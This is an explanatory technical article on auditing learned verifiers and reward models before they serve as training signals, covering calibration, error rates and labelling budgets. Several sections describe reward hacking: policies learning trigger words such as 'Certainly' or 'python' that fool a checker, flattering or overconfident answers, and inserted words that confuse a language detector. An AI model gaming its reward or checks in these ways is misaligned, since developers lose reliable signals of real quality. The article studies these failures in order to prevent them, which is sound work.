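# Auditing learned verifiers before using them as training signals: calibration, shortcuts and faithful explanations

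## What is a learned verifier, and why audit it before training on its scores?

A learned verifier is a model trained to score another model's outputs. Developers of large language models use one when no fixed rule can settle whether an output is good, as with a written proof, a summary or a piece of advice. They may use its scores to choose training examples, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In both cases, the verifier's mistakes affect what the model learns. An audit is an attempt to find those mistakes before training begins.

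Suppose a competition problem asks for the largest integer with a certain property, and for a proof that no larger integer has it. A short program can score the number by rule, extracting it from the policy's solution, comparing it with the answer key and returning 1 or 0. The proof has no answer key, so a learned model can score it instead. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. If a solution guesses the right number but its proof has a fatal error, the program returns 1. The grader should return 0, but one has to measure whether it does.

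### Exact checkers, and how exact they are

The program that compares numbers is an exact checker, meaning it decides correctness by a fixed rule. Unit tests for code are also exact checkers, as are proof assistants, which check formally written proofs line by line. An exact checker can still return the wrong answer, because "exact" means only that the rule is fixed.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, ran into this problem when choosing among five rule-based checkers for mathematics training. One lost information while parsing, so an answer of *a*² became *a*. Another sometimes stalled. Two more had higher rates of both false acceptances and false rejections than Math-Verify, the checker they adopted, which can itself fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers. These observations come from inspection, and the team gives no error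 rates. Their code checker could not handle problems where one input has several valid outputs.

A perfect match with the key is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the same project, human reviewers found problems that were missing parts, such as "Which of the following numbers is equal to 33 million?" with no numbers listed. The models had still matched the key on these problems at least once in 16 attempts, perhaps because they had seen similar problems in earlier training or because the answers were easy to guess.

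Rule-based and learned verifiers both have flaws, but developers find them in different ways. A developer can read a parsing rule, see that it drops exponents and fix it. A learned verifier has no such rule to read, so the developer has to infer its errors from its behaviour on examples or from its internal workings.

### Kinds of learned verifier

| Kind | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
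| Scalar reward model | A prompt and a response | One number without fixed bounds; higher means better |
| Classifier | A prompt, a response and a question such as "is the final answer correct?" | A probability for each possible reply |
| Reference-comparing model | A response and a known answer | Match or no match, sometimes with a probability |
| Process reward model | A solution split into steps | A score for every step |
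| Generative reward model | A prompt and one or more responses | A written rationale, then a verdict or score |
| Rubric grader | A response and a list of criteria | A mark per criterion, or one overall mark |

The scalar reward model is the oldest of these in common use. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that response *a* beats response *b* on prompt *x* to

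$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big),$$

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores on the same prompt enters the formula. Add 5 to every score on one prompt and the fit to the human preferences is exactly as good as before. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore need not mean what a score of 3 means on another.

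A classifier at least returns a number in the right range. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a study from the company FuturixAI, describes the classifier most relevant to this section. It is a 26-billion-parameter model that answers a multiple-choice question about a response in a single pass, without writing any text. The probability it gives to "correct" becomes the reward.

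Models that compare an answer with a reference are similar to exact checkers. They still need an answer key, but they can recognise a correct answer in an unusual format, where the parsing rules above fail. However, they also introduce model errors into the comparison.

The rows of the table overlap. For instance, a generative reward model can use a rubric or comment on a proof step by step. An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to assess outputs. It is also a generative reward model when it writes out its reasons before giving a verdict and that verdict serves as a reward.

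### What developers do with the scores

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, describes several uses of learned verifiers. To teach the model to use software tools, the team simulated tasks with thousands of artificial agents and more than 20,000 synthetic tools, attached a rubric to each task, and had a language model judge every attempt. They then filtered the attempts, keeping only those that passed as training data. The team also used an internal verifier to choose the best of several attempts at software repair problems, which is called best-of-*n* selection. For creative writing and open-ended questions, they used model judgments as the reward in reinforcement learning.

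Two rates describe how well a verifier accepts or rejects outputs. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The share of accepted outputs that are correct also depends on how often the policy is right. In a run on hard mathematics problems reported by Agnihotri and Kapoor, the policy answered correctly only 17% of the time, and the verifier accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. They used the verifier as a reward. If it were used to filter 1,000 of these answers instead, it would keep about 110 correct ones and about 80 wrong ones. Roughly two in five of the kept answers would be wrong, despite the low false-positive rate, because most of the policy's answers were wrong to begin with.

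A verifier's errors matter more in best-of-*n*, which picks the highest-scoring output and so favours outputs the verifier overrates. Reinforcement learning applies similar selection at every training step and updates the policy based on the result.

### How a score becomes a training signal

Many current methods turn scores into updates by comparing responses to the same prompt with one another. The policy writes a group of *n* responses, the verifier gives them scores *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and the group-relative advantage of response *i* is

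$$A_i = r_i - \bar r \qquad\text{or}\qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and std its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The version with division belongs to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as He and colleagues set it out. Agnihotri and Kapoor leave the division out, and Moonshot's method for Kimi K2 also subtracts the mean without dividing.

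Take four responses, of which A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. The scores here are invented for illustration.

| Response | Score from the key | Advantage (key) | Score from the verifier | Advantage (verifier) | Same, divided by std |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | +0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.46 |
| B, correct | 1 | +0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.73 |
| C, wrong | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.37 |
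| D, wrong | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.10 |

Training on the verifier's scores discourages the correct response B and encourages the wrong response C. The group average doesn't reveal these errors, because the mean score is 0.5 and half of the responses are correct.

Some scoring errors cancel out when the advantages are computed. If the verifier scored all four responses 0.2 too low, every advantage would stay the same. If it halved the differences between scores, the plain advantages would halve and the divided ones would not change. The damage in this table comes from the verifier ranking B below C.

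The division causes a problem when all the responses are about equally bad. An answer key gives four wrong answers 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. A learned verifier might give them 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09. Without division, the advantages are at most 0.01 in size. With it, they become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference that may be pure noise in the verifier changes the policy about as much as the gap between A and D did. But scoring small differences among failures is also part of the appeal of learned verifiers, because some failed attempts are closer to correct than others. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's training set of 5,584 problems, the untrained policy failed all eight attempts on 823, so an answer key gives no signal on those problems.

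### Reward hacking

The true reward is the score that a perfect judge of the intended quality would give. Reward hacking happens when the policy raises the verifier's score while the true reward stagnates or falls. It requires no intention on the policy's part. If compliments to the user raise the score a little, responses with compliments get positive advantages, the policy writes more of them, and the next round of training starts from that updated policy.

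The Kimi K2 rubrics appear to contain traces of this. Moonshot added prescriptive rules to its judge's instructions with the stated aim of eliminating reward hacking. One rule forbids opening a response with praise for the user or the question, and another penalises any sentence explaining why the response is good. But the rules also discourage disclaimers and hedging, which may have given the model a new way to exploit the judge. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the framework may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is ambiguous.

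The classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used one reward model in place of a human judge, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against those trained models. The trained models' scores kept rising, while the stand-in judge's score rose at first and then fell. Language models have changed a great deal since, and the study's particular curves may not hold for today's generative judges. But a rising verifier score still looks the same during training whether the policy is improving or has found a weakness in the verifier. Developers need some other measurement to tell the two apart, which is the main reason to have one ready before training begins.

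### What laboratories use now

DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, already used its own language model as a judge in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes combining several of the model's votes to give feedback on open-ended questions. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of judging ability, was 87.0%, or 89.6% with six votes. For reasoning tasks, however, Agnihotri and Kapoor note that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when training DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model, because of hacking and cost.

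By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had stopped using scalar reward models in this stage of training. For tasks that are hard to verify, it now uses a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments of answers. Kimi K2 also ranks its own responses in pairs against rubrics, and its team keeps updating this critic during training on outputs from tasks with verifiable rewards, which provide an objective signal. For *Kimi K3* (2026), a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor published in July, Agnihotri and Kapoor describe a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that GLM-5 and Qwen3 also use rubric-like criteria somewhere in their training or data pipelines,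 and notes that developers often document these practices only in part.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also state that none of the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 shows whether the judge's scores are calibrated, for example whether about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are correct. The laboratories' descriptions of their judges for the first two models are consistent with this. DeepSeek calls its scoring "highly robust" where it introduces the method, but gives no calibration figure or error rate there. Moonshot writes that its critic "continuously recalibrates its evaluation standards", but this refers to updates during training, not to measured agreement between scores and outcomes. For Kimi K3, the only support given here is Agnihotri and Kapoor's reading of the report.

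They seem to read too much into the Kimi K2 report's plan for finer handling of "calibrated uncertainty", which they cite as if it concerned the judge's scores. In context, the plan is about the answers. The rubric penalizes responses that admit doubt, and the team would like to treat such responses more fairly.

These laboratories may well test their judges without publishing the results. A judge that only ranks responses in pairs gives no score, such as 0.8, to check for calibration, but one can still measure how often the response it prefers is the better one. From the public record, outsiders know roughly what kind of verifier trained these models, but very little about how often it was wrong.

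### Three questions for an audit

An audit of a learned verifier should answer three questions. The first is whether a developer can read the scores as probabilities. The second is whether the verifier responds to the intended quality or to a shortcut, a feature such as length that merely correlated with quality in the verifier's own training data. The third, if the verifier writes out its reasons, is whether those reasons are sound and whether they produced the score. Both need checking because a verdict can be right for bad reasons. Shao and colleagues point out that a verifier rewarded only for matching experts' grades can receive full reward while reporting flaws that the proof doesn't have.

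Doing well on one of these questions is little evidence that a verifier will do well on the others. Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier ranked answers to the hard mathematics problems well, scoring a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time. It also didn't favor long answers. Among wrong answers, longer ones tended to get lower rewards (a correlation of −0.48), and the policy's answers did not grow longer over the run. The verifier therefore avoided one familiar shortcut, though only in one run with a small policy, on mathematics, and by its makers' own measurement. But it overestimated how often the policy was right, giving an average probability of correctness of 0.28 when the policy was right 17% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the scores on answers of mixed difficulty from other models, and that calibration did not hold on problems where 83% of the answers were wrong.

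## Which verifier errors harm training, and how many labelled cases reveal them?

On hard mathematics problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier accepted 65% of correct answers and 9–10% of wrong ones. Those two rates predict the effect on training only if the errors are random. If the accepted wrong answers share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, training with the same two rates could go well or could leave the policy solving almost nothing.

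### Errors that fall at random

Take a verifier that returns 1 or 0, and suppose that its true-positive rate (TPR) is the same for every correct output and its false-positive rate (FPR) the same for every wrong one. If the policy is correct with probability *p*, its expected reward is

$$E[r] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p) = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,p.$$

The standalone FPR term is the same for every response, so it cancels out of the advantages. This leaves *p* × (TPR − FPR), where TPR − FPR is known as Youden's *J*. A perfect verifier has *J* = 1 and a coin toss has *J* = 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor's rates give a *J* of about 0.55. If their verifier had only accepted or rejected answers, correct answers would still have scored higher than wrong ones on average, but by about 0.55 instead of 1.

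Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole run of GRPO. In their simplest model the policy's outputs are either good or bad, and the probability *p* of a good one changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = q(1-q), \qquad q = \mathrm{FPR} + J p,$$

where η is the learning rate, *q* the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. (Their own *p* is the probability of a bad output, so the sign here is reversed.) Everything on the right except *J* is positive. If *J* is above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If *J* is zero it drifts, and if *J* is negative it falls towards nothing. Hence the title: as long as *J* is positive, noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. The team injected errors into the rewards of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on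 Python tasks, and validation accuracy did switch from rising to falling as *J* crossed zero.

That prediction about the endpoint assumes unlimited training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports the final scores from Rad and colleagues' runs. With clean rewards, the score was 20.8. At *J* = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives (rejected correct outputs) and 14.6 when most were false positives. So noise lowered the final score within a fixed training budget, and the size of the drop differed between two verifiers with the same *J*.

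Part of the reason is that σ in the formula depends on how often the policy is right. The table gives *J*/σ, the average gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong output in a large group, for two verifiers with *J* = 0.3. One makes only false negatives and the other makes only false positives.

| Verifier | Policy correct 10% of the time | Policy correct 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (*J* = 1) | 3.33 | 3.33 |
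| Only false negatives (TPR 0.3, FPR 0) | 1.76 | 0.68 |
| Only false positives (TPR 1, FPR 0.7) | 0.68 | 1.76 |

When the policy mostly fails, a verifier without false positives rewards few outputs, so each reward stands out from its group. False positives weaken that contrast. When the policy mostly succeeds, the few unrewarded outputs stand out instead, and false negatives weaken the contrast. In groups of eight, the differences are smaller (0.76 against 0.60 instead of 1.76 against 0.68) but in the same direction.

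### Errors that the policy can bring about

The derivation used one FPR for all wrong outputs. Now let it depend on a feature of the output, such as an opening phrase. The verifier accepts wrong outputs with the phrase at rate φ₁ and wrong outputs without it at rate φ₀. If a share *s* of the wrong outputs contains the phrase, the expected reward becomes

$$E[r] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + (1-p)\big[\varphi_0 + (\varphi_1-\varphi_0)\,s\big].$$

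The policy can now raise its reward by solving more tasks, which raises *p*, or by writing the phrase more often, which raises *s*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that TPR is 0.95, φ₀ is 0.04, φ₁ is 1, and 1% of wrong outputs contain the phrase before training. The overall FPR is then about 5% and *J* is 0.90, which looks excellent. A policy that solves 10% of its tasks gets an average reward of 0.14. If it learned to solve every task, it would get 0.95. If it still solved only 10% but put the phrase in every wrong output, it would get 0.995. FPR would then be 100% and *J* would be −0.05, even though the verifier had not changed.

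*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random noise from systematic errors. With random noise, the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the output is correct, while with systematic errors it also depends on the question and the output itself. Under random noise, FPR and TPR stay fixed throughout training, so an audit can measure them once. Under systematic errors, they depend partly on the policy.

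### What the experiments found

In most experiments on this question, researchers treat an exact checker's verdicts as the true reward, then train the policy with a corrupted version of that checker or a replacement. They can then use the exact verdicts to see what the policy learned from the bad signal.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report the result most favourable to noisy verifiers in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises with three unit tests each, and scored it on 90 other exercises by the average share of tests passed, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Each time a prompt came up in training, they decided at random whether to invert every test result for the whole group of responses to it. The untrained model scored 0.487, and training with no inverted results raised this to 0.890. Compared with that score, inverting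 20% of groups led to a loss of under 1 percentage point, and inverting 30% led to a loss of 2.0 points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so training may tolerate less noise than the averages suggest.

This is one of the least harmful kinds of noise. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage, so with 20% of groups inverted, the expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one, and the expected advantages still rank the responses in the same order. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the rewards of individual responses at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 (from only two runs), compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 without noise.

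They also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's own scores for it kept rising. The smaller judge is therefore an exception to the paper's title, which calls imperfect verifiers good enough. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct test outcomes they saw, so a high TPR did not prevent the decline. Each judge was used in a single run and graded a different policy's outputs, so the results can't show which property of the smaller judge caused the harm.

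Mitsuhashi and colleagues (*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, 2026) injected false positives and false negatives separately. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and varied the number of responses per prompt to see whether more computation could make up for a worse verifier. The extra computation mostly failed to close the accuracy gap, and its returns diminished sharply. False negatives degraded performance faster than false positives.

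Egashira and colleagues designed errors that a policy could learn to trigger or avoid. Their task was adding and subtracting long decimals, and they tuned its difficulty so that both of their models started at a reward of about 0.2 and reached 0.9 with a clean checker. They compared random noise with several systematic patterns:

| Error built into the checker | What happened to the true reward |
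|---|---|
| Random flips at moderate rates | Delay, then a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Delay, while the policy drops the format |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Plateau below the clean level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

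A policy that learned to write "Certainly" put the word before otherwise mostly sound arithmetic, while one that learned to write "python" stopped calculating and produced code-like text followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a clean checker.

To predict which would happen, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger *t* as

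$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where *S*ₜ is the set of outputs containing the trigger and *A*\* is the advantage computed from the true reward. It is positive when outputs with the trigger are better than average. They then ran many trainings with different three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one tended to lead to a plateau. Rare phrases mattered less, but those with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because the policy learned them alongside correct behaviour.

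One of their comparisons is direct evidence against judging a verifier by its error rates. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right number. When they restricted it to one side, it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so it had a lower FPR at the start and a higher *J*. But training went worse, especially for the larger model, OLMo3-7B. A plausible reason is that the one-sided error pushed the policy steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

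### Why the results are compatible

Plesner and colleagues drew their noise at random each time, so no way of writing a program could make an error more likely. Egashira and colleagues built in errors that certain outputs triggered every time. Both sets of findings can be right, and the 4-billion-parameter judge suggests that learned verifiers may err in either way.

The plateaus are consistent with Rad and colleagues' theory. Their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment, and they note that TPR and FPR may drift during a run. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted approximate answers, its FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. *J* was then near zero, and the equation predicts that learning stops, as it did. A value of *J* measured before training therefore can't be treated as a constant.

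The dispute over false negatives is harder to settle. The equal-*J* table suggests that they hurt more when the policy already succeeds often. That may be the case for Mitsuhashi and colleagues' grade-school problems, while Rad and colleagues' policy scored only about 21 even after clean training. But the success rate can't be the whole explanation. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of about 48%, where the formula predicts little difference between the two kinds of error, yet 10% false negatives lowered the average from 48.4 to 47.8 and 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8. Plesner and colleagues' experiment can't settle the dispute, although Gupta and Joshi cite it as advice to favour precision (the share of accepted outputs that are correct). Its errors hit whole groups in such a way that swapping the two error rates leaves the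 distribution of advantages unchanged, and Plesner and colleagues disclaim any general preference in the current version of their paper.

Some systematic errors do little harm because the policy can't exploit them across many prompts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the unit tests that ship with the same Python exercises, which accept certain wrong programs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and that wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. A feature is dangerous when the verifier rewards it and the policy can produce it on many prompts, whereas a gap in one exercise's tests doesn't help the policy on the next exercise.

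False negatives can also be systematic, and their effect then depends on whether the policy can avoid them. Under the checker that rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the policy can't avoid the error and learns nothing in that subject. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a worse result with judges that were only less likely to accept some kinds of answer, because the trained model consistently refused to give those answers.

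### When the verifier filters training data

For a filter, the figure that matters is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. If the policy solves 10% of tasks, then out of 10,000 outputs the verifier keeps 950 of the 1,000 correct ones and 450 of the 9,000 wrong ones, so 68% of the kept outputs are correct. If the policy solves 1%, the verifier keeps 95 correct outputs and 495 wrong ones, so only 16% are correct. *J* is 0.90 in both cases. To reach 95% precision at the lower solve rate, the verifier would need an FPR of about 0.05%, which means accepting only one in every 2,000 wrong outputs. Filters are therefore least reliable on the tasks that models rarely solve, where developers most want new training data.

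Real verifiers can miss most wrong outputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured what share of wrong outputs three kinds of verifier flagged. Public unit tests for code flagged 82–91%, and constraint checks for logic puzzles flagged 35–56%. A language model checking olympiad solutions flagged only 9–13%, a false positive rate (FPR) of around 90%. Its acceptances were therefore not useful evidence, but almost everything it rejected was wrong, so the paper proposes training on the rejections alone.

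Best-of-*n* selection has a similar weakness. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that false positives limit its accuracy, while false negatives only increase the number of candidates needed. Suppose the policy is right 10% of the time and the developer picks at random among the accepted outputs. With an FPR of 5% and no false negatives, the chosen output is correct at most about 69% of the time, however many candidates the policy generates. With no false positives and half of the correct outputs rejected, 50 candidates include at least one accepted output 92% of the time, and any accepted output is correct.

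Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected outputs, so low precision is less damaging there, provided that the errors are random. Suppose the policy solves a set of tasks 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 groups of eight outputs, about 77 contain a correct output, and about 311 contain no correct output but at least one accepted wrong one. Most of the updates therefore reinforce wrong outputs. These updates largely cancel if the accepted wrong outputs share no feature, so the few correct outputs determine what the policy learns. If the wrong outputs share a feature, the updates add up and reinforce it.

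### How many cases to label

Suppose an audit collects *n* wrong outputs and the verifier accepts none of them. If the verifier's true FPR is *f*, the probability of this result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the FPR is the largest *f* for which this probability is at least 5%, which is about 3/*n*. With 300 wrong outputs, the bound is about 1%.

In Egashira and colleagues' set-up, the verifier scores 256 outputs at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. If 30% of them are wrong, a verifier with a false positive rate of 1% rewards 384 of the 38,400 wrong outputs.

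| Wrong outputs labelled, none accepted | 95% upper bound on FPR | False rewards at that rate, out of 38,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,152 |
| 300 | 1% | 384 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 115 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 38 |

Reducing the last column to 1 would take about 115,000 labelled wrong outputs, three times as many as the run produces. A sample with no verifier errors can rule out a high error rate, but it would be too expensive to label enough outputs to rule out the few dozen false rewards from which a policy might learn to exploit the verifier. A total of 384 false rewards would hardly matter if they were scattered over unrelated outputs.

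The bound also counts only wrong outputs, so if the policy is right 90% of the time, an auditor must label about 3,000 outputs to find 300 wrong ones. Estimating *J* requires both correct and wrong outputs. With 300 of each, and true acceptance rates of 0.95 for correct outputs and 0.05 for wrong ones, the 95% interval around *J* is roughly ±3.5 points, too wide to separate two good verifiers. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers publish such an interval, or both error rates, measured on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, because the rates can change in between.

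Outputs for the same prompt are not independent evidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to one prompt, though some of that correlation may reflect the prompt's difficulty. If a learned verifier's false acceptances clustered that strongly, 300 wrong outputs taken eight to a prompt would give only as much information as about 64 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1% to nearly 5%. It is better to label one output from each of 300 prompts.

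### Which outputs to label

Most of the outputs labelled in a random sample are ones that the verifier rejects. In the earlier example, the policy solves 10% of tasks, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones. A random sample of 300 outputs then contains about 13 false acceptances, while a sample of 300 accepted outputs contains about 96. Thirteen examples are enough to estimate a rate roughly, but 96 give a reader some chance of noticing a shared pattern, such as a third of them opening with the same phrase.

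It also helps to label extra high-scoring outputs, because training will produce more of them. The average wrong output before training is a poor guide to what the policy will write after a few hundred updates. An auditor can partly anticipate these later outputs by sampling, say, 64 responses to each prompt from the policy and labelling the one the verifier scores highest. This finds only features that the policy already produces occasionally.

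A sample that over-represents high scores no longer gives the overall FPR directly, so the auditor has to record each output's probability of entering the sample and weight its label by the inverse of that probability. The auditor must also label some rejected outputs, or the audit will miss false negatives entirely. Finding false negatives by hand takes many labels. In the same example, only 50 of every 8,600 rejected outputs are correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a less laborious method, by Cai and colleagues, that sends about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model and uses that model's labels to estimate the false-negative rate.

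Looking for the features themselves takes more data. Egashira and colleagues used 10,240 outputs, 16 for each of 640 questions, to estimate the frequency and conditional advantage of each three-token phrase. This was practical because their task has an exact checker, which could label every output automatically.

### Where the labels come from

Exact checkers are the easiest source of labelled cases. An auditor can run the learned verifier on problems with an answer key, hide the key from it, and compare thousands of its verdicts with the checker's. The results apply only to those problems, so they don't establish whether a verifier that grades final answers well also grades proofs or advice well.

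Errors in the answer key can also badly distort the measured FPR. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers accept on average 86–93% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones. Suppose a policy answers 900 of 1,000 problems correctly, and the rule used as the key rejects 7% of those correct answers and all 100 wrong ones. The rule then labels 163 answers as wrong, of which 63 are correct. A flawless learned verifier would accept those 63, so the audit would report an FPR of 39%. Auditors should therefore read the cases where the verifier and the key disagree before attributing the errors to the verifier.

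For proofs, advice and most writing, experts are the only source of labels that doesn't depend on another program, so their time limits the sample size. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) suggests that one good use of that time is labelling cases where verifiers disagree. The study compared language models as judges of whether citations support the claims attached to them. On the cases where the judges disagreed, their ranking changed, and no single model reliably matched the human adjudicators' final label. Judges with similar overall accuracy also differed considerably in their false-positive and false-negative rates.

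The same study recommends choosing judges that agree with one another, or combining judges that disagree, to reduce noise in the reward. This is sound for random errors, but two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal it.

Suppose a verifier accepts 50 of 1,000 wrong outputs, an FPR of 5%, and a second model with the same FPR supplies the audit labels. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model rejects about 47 of those 50, and the measured FPR is about 5%. If it accepts half of the 50, the measured FPR falls to about 2.6%. If it makes the same errors as the verifier, the measured FPR is zero. Having the second model label more outputs doesn't correct the estimate, because it will keep missing the errors it shares with the verifier.

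Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured how far this happens among 18 language models from six families. Two models will often fail on the same question simply because it is hard. To allow for that, the team estimated each question's difficulty from the other 16 models, and from it each model's probability of failing. Their index for models *i* and *j* over *T* questions is

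$$\mathrm{BEI}_w(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t^{\,w}\,\big(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\big),$$

where *Y* is 1 if the model fails, *p* is its expected probability of failing, *a* is the share of the other models that succeed, and *w* sets how much extra weight easy questions get. If two models should each fail an easy kind of question 10% of the time, independence predicts that both fail 1% of the time. A joint failure rate of 6% would be evidence of a shared weakness. A second index asks whether the two models also choose the same wrong option more often than its general appeal would explain.

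The team found statistically significant dependence, which correlated with judges endorsing too many wrong answers. The correlations for the two indices were 0.51 and 0.52 on one set of multiple-choice questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a mathematics benchmark. These moderate correlations don't establish the cause, though shared training data and training on other models' outputs are obvious candidates. A judge that would have made the same mistake is also less able to spot it.

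Adding more judge models helps less than you might hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that resembled each other or the model being assessed, and gained 3.5 percentage points in accuracy over a majority vote. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that a jury of judges preserved a doubt its members shared, and that the policy trained on the jury's scores learned the same doubt.

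An auditor who uses a second model to reduce expert labelling should have experts check a random sample of the outputs that both models accept, as well as the cases where the models disagree. Checking only the disagreements would miss every false acceptance that the models share.

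## How is the calibration of a verifier's scores measured and repaired?

An auditor who has labeled outputs to estimate error rates can use the same labels to check whether the verifier's scores work as probabilities, so that, for example, about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are correct. The check needs only a score and a correctness label for each output. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that researchers who use language models as judges or to generate training data rely on the models' confidence being calibrated without checking that it is.

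### Where the probability comes from

A classifier computes one number from the prompt and the response, then maps it to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained such classifiers on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so the classifiers learned probabilities for a setting where half of all solutions are correct. Suppose the policy is right 17% of the time and nothing else changes. The odds that an output scored 0.8 is correct fall from 4 to 1 in the balanced setting to about 0.82 to 1, so such outputs are correct only about 45% of the time.

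Zhang and colleagues' own proposal was to train a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and to use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The model also gives some probability to spelling variants and to irrelevant tokens. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, therefore add up the variants of each verdict and compare only those two totals:

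$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{Q_{\text{yes}}}{Q_{\text{yes}} + Q_{\text{no}}},$$

where *Q*_yes and *Q*_no are the total probabilities of the variants of "yes" and "no" at the point where the verdict appears. With totals of 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

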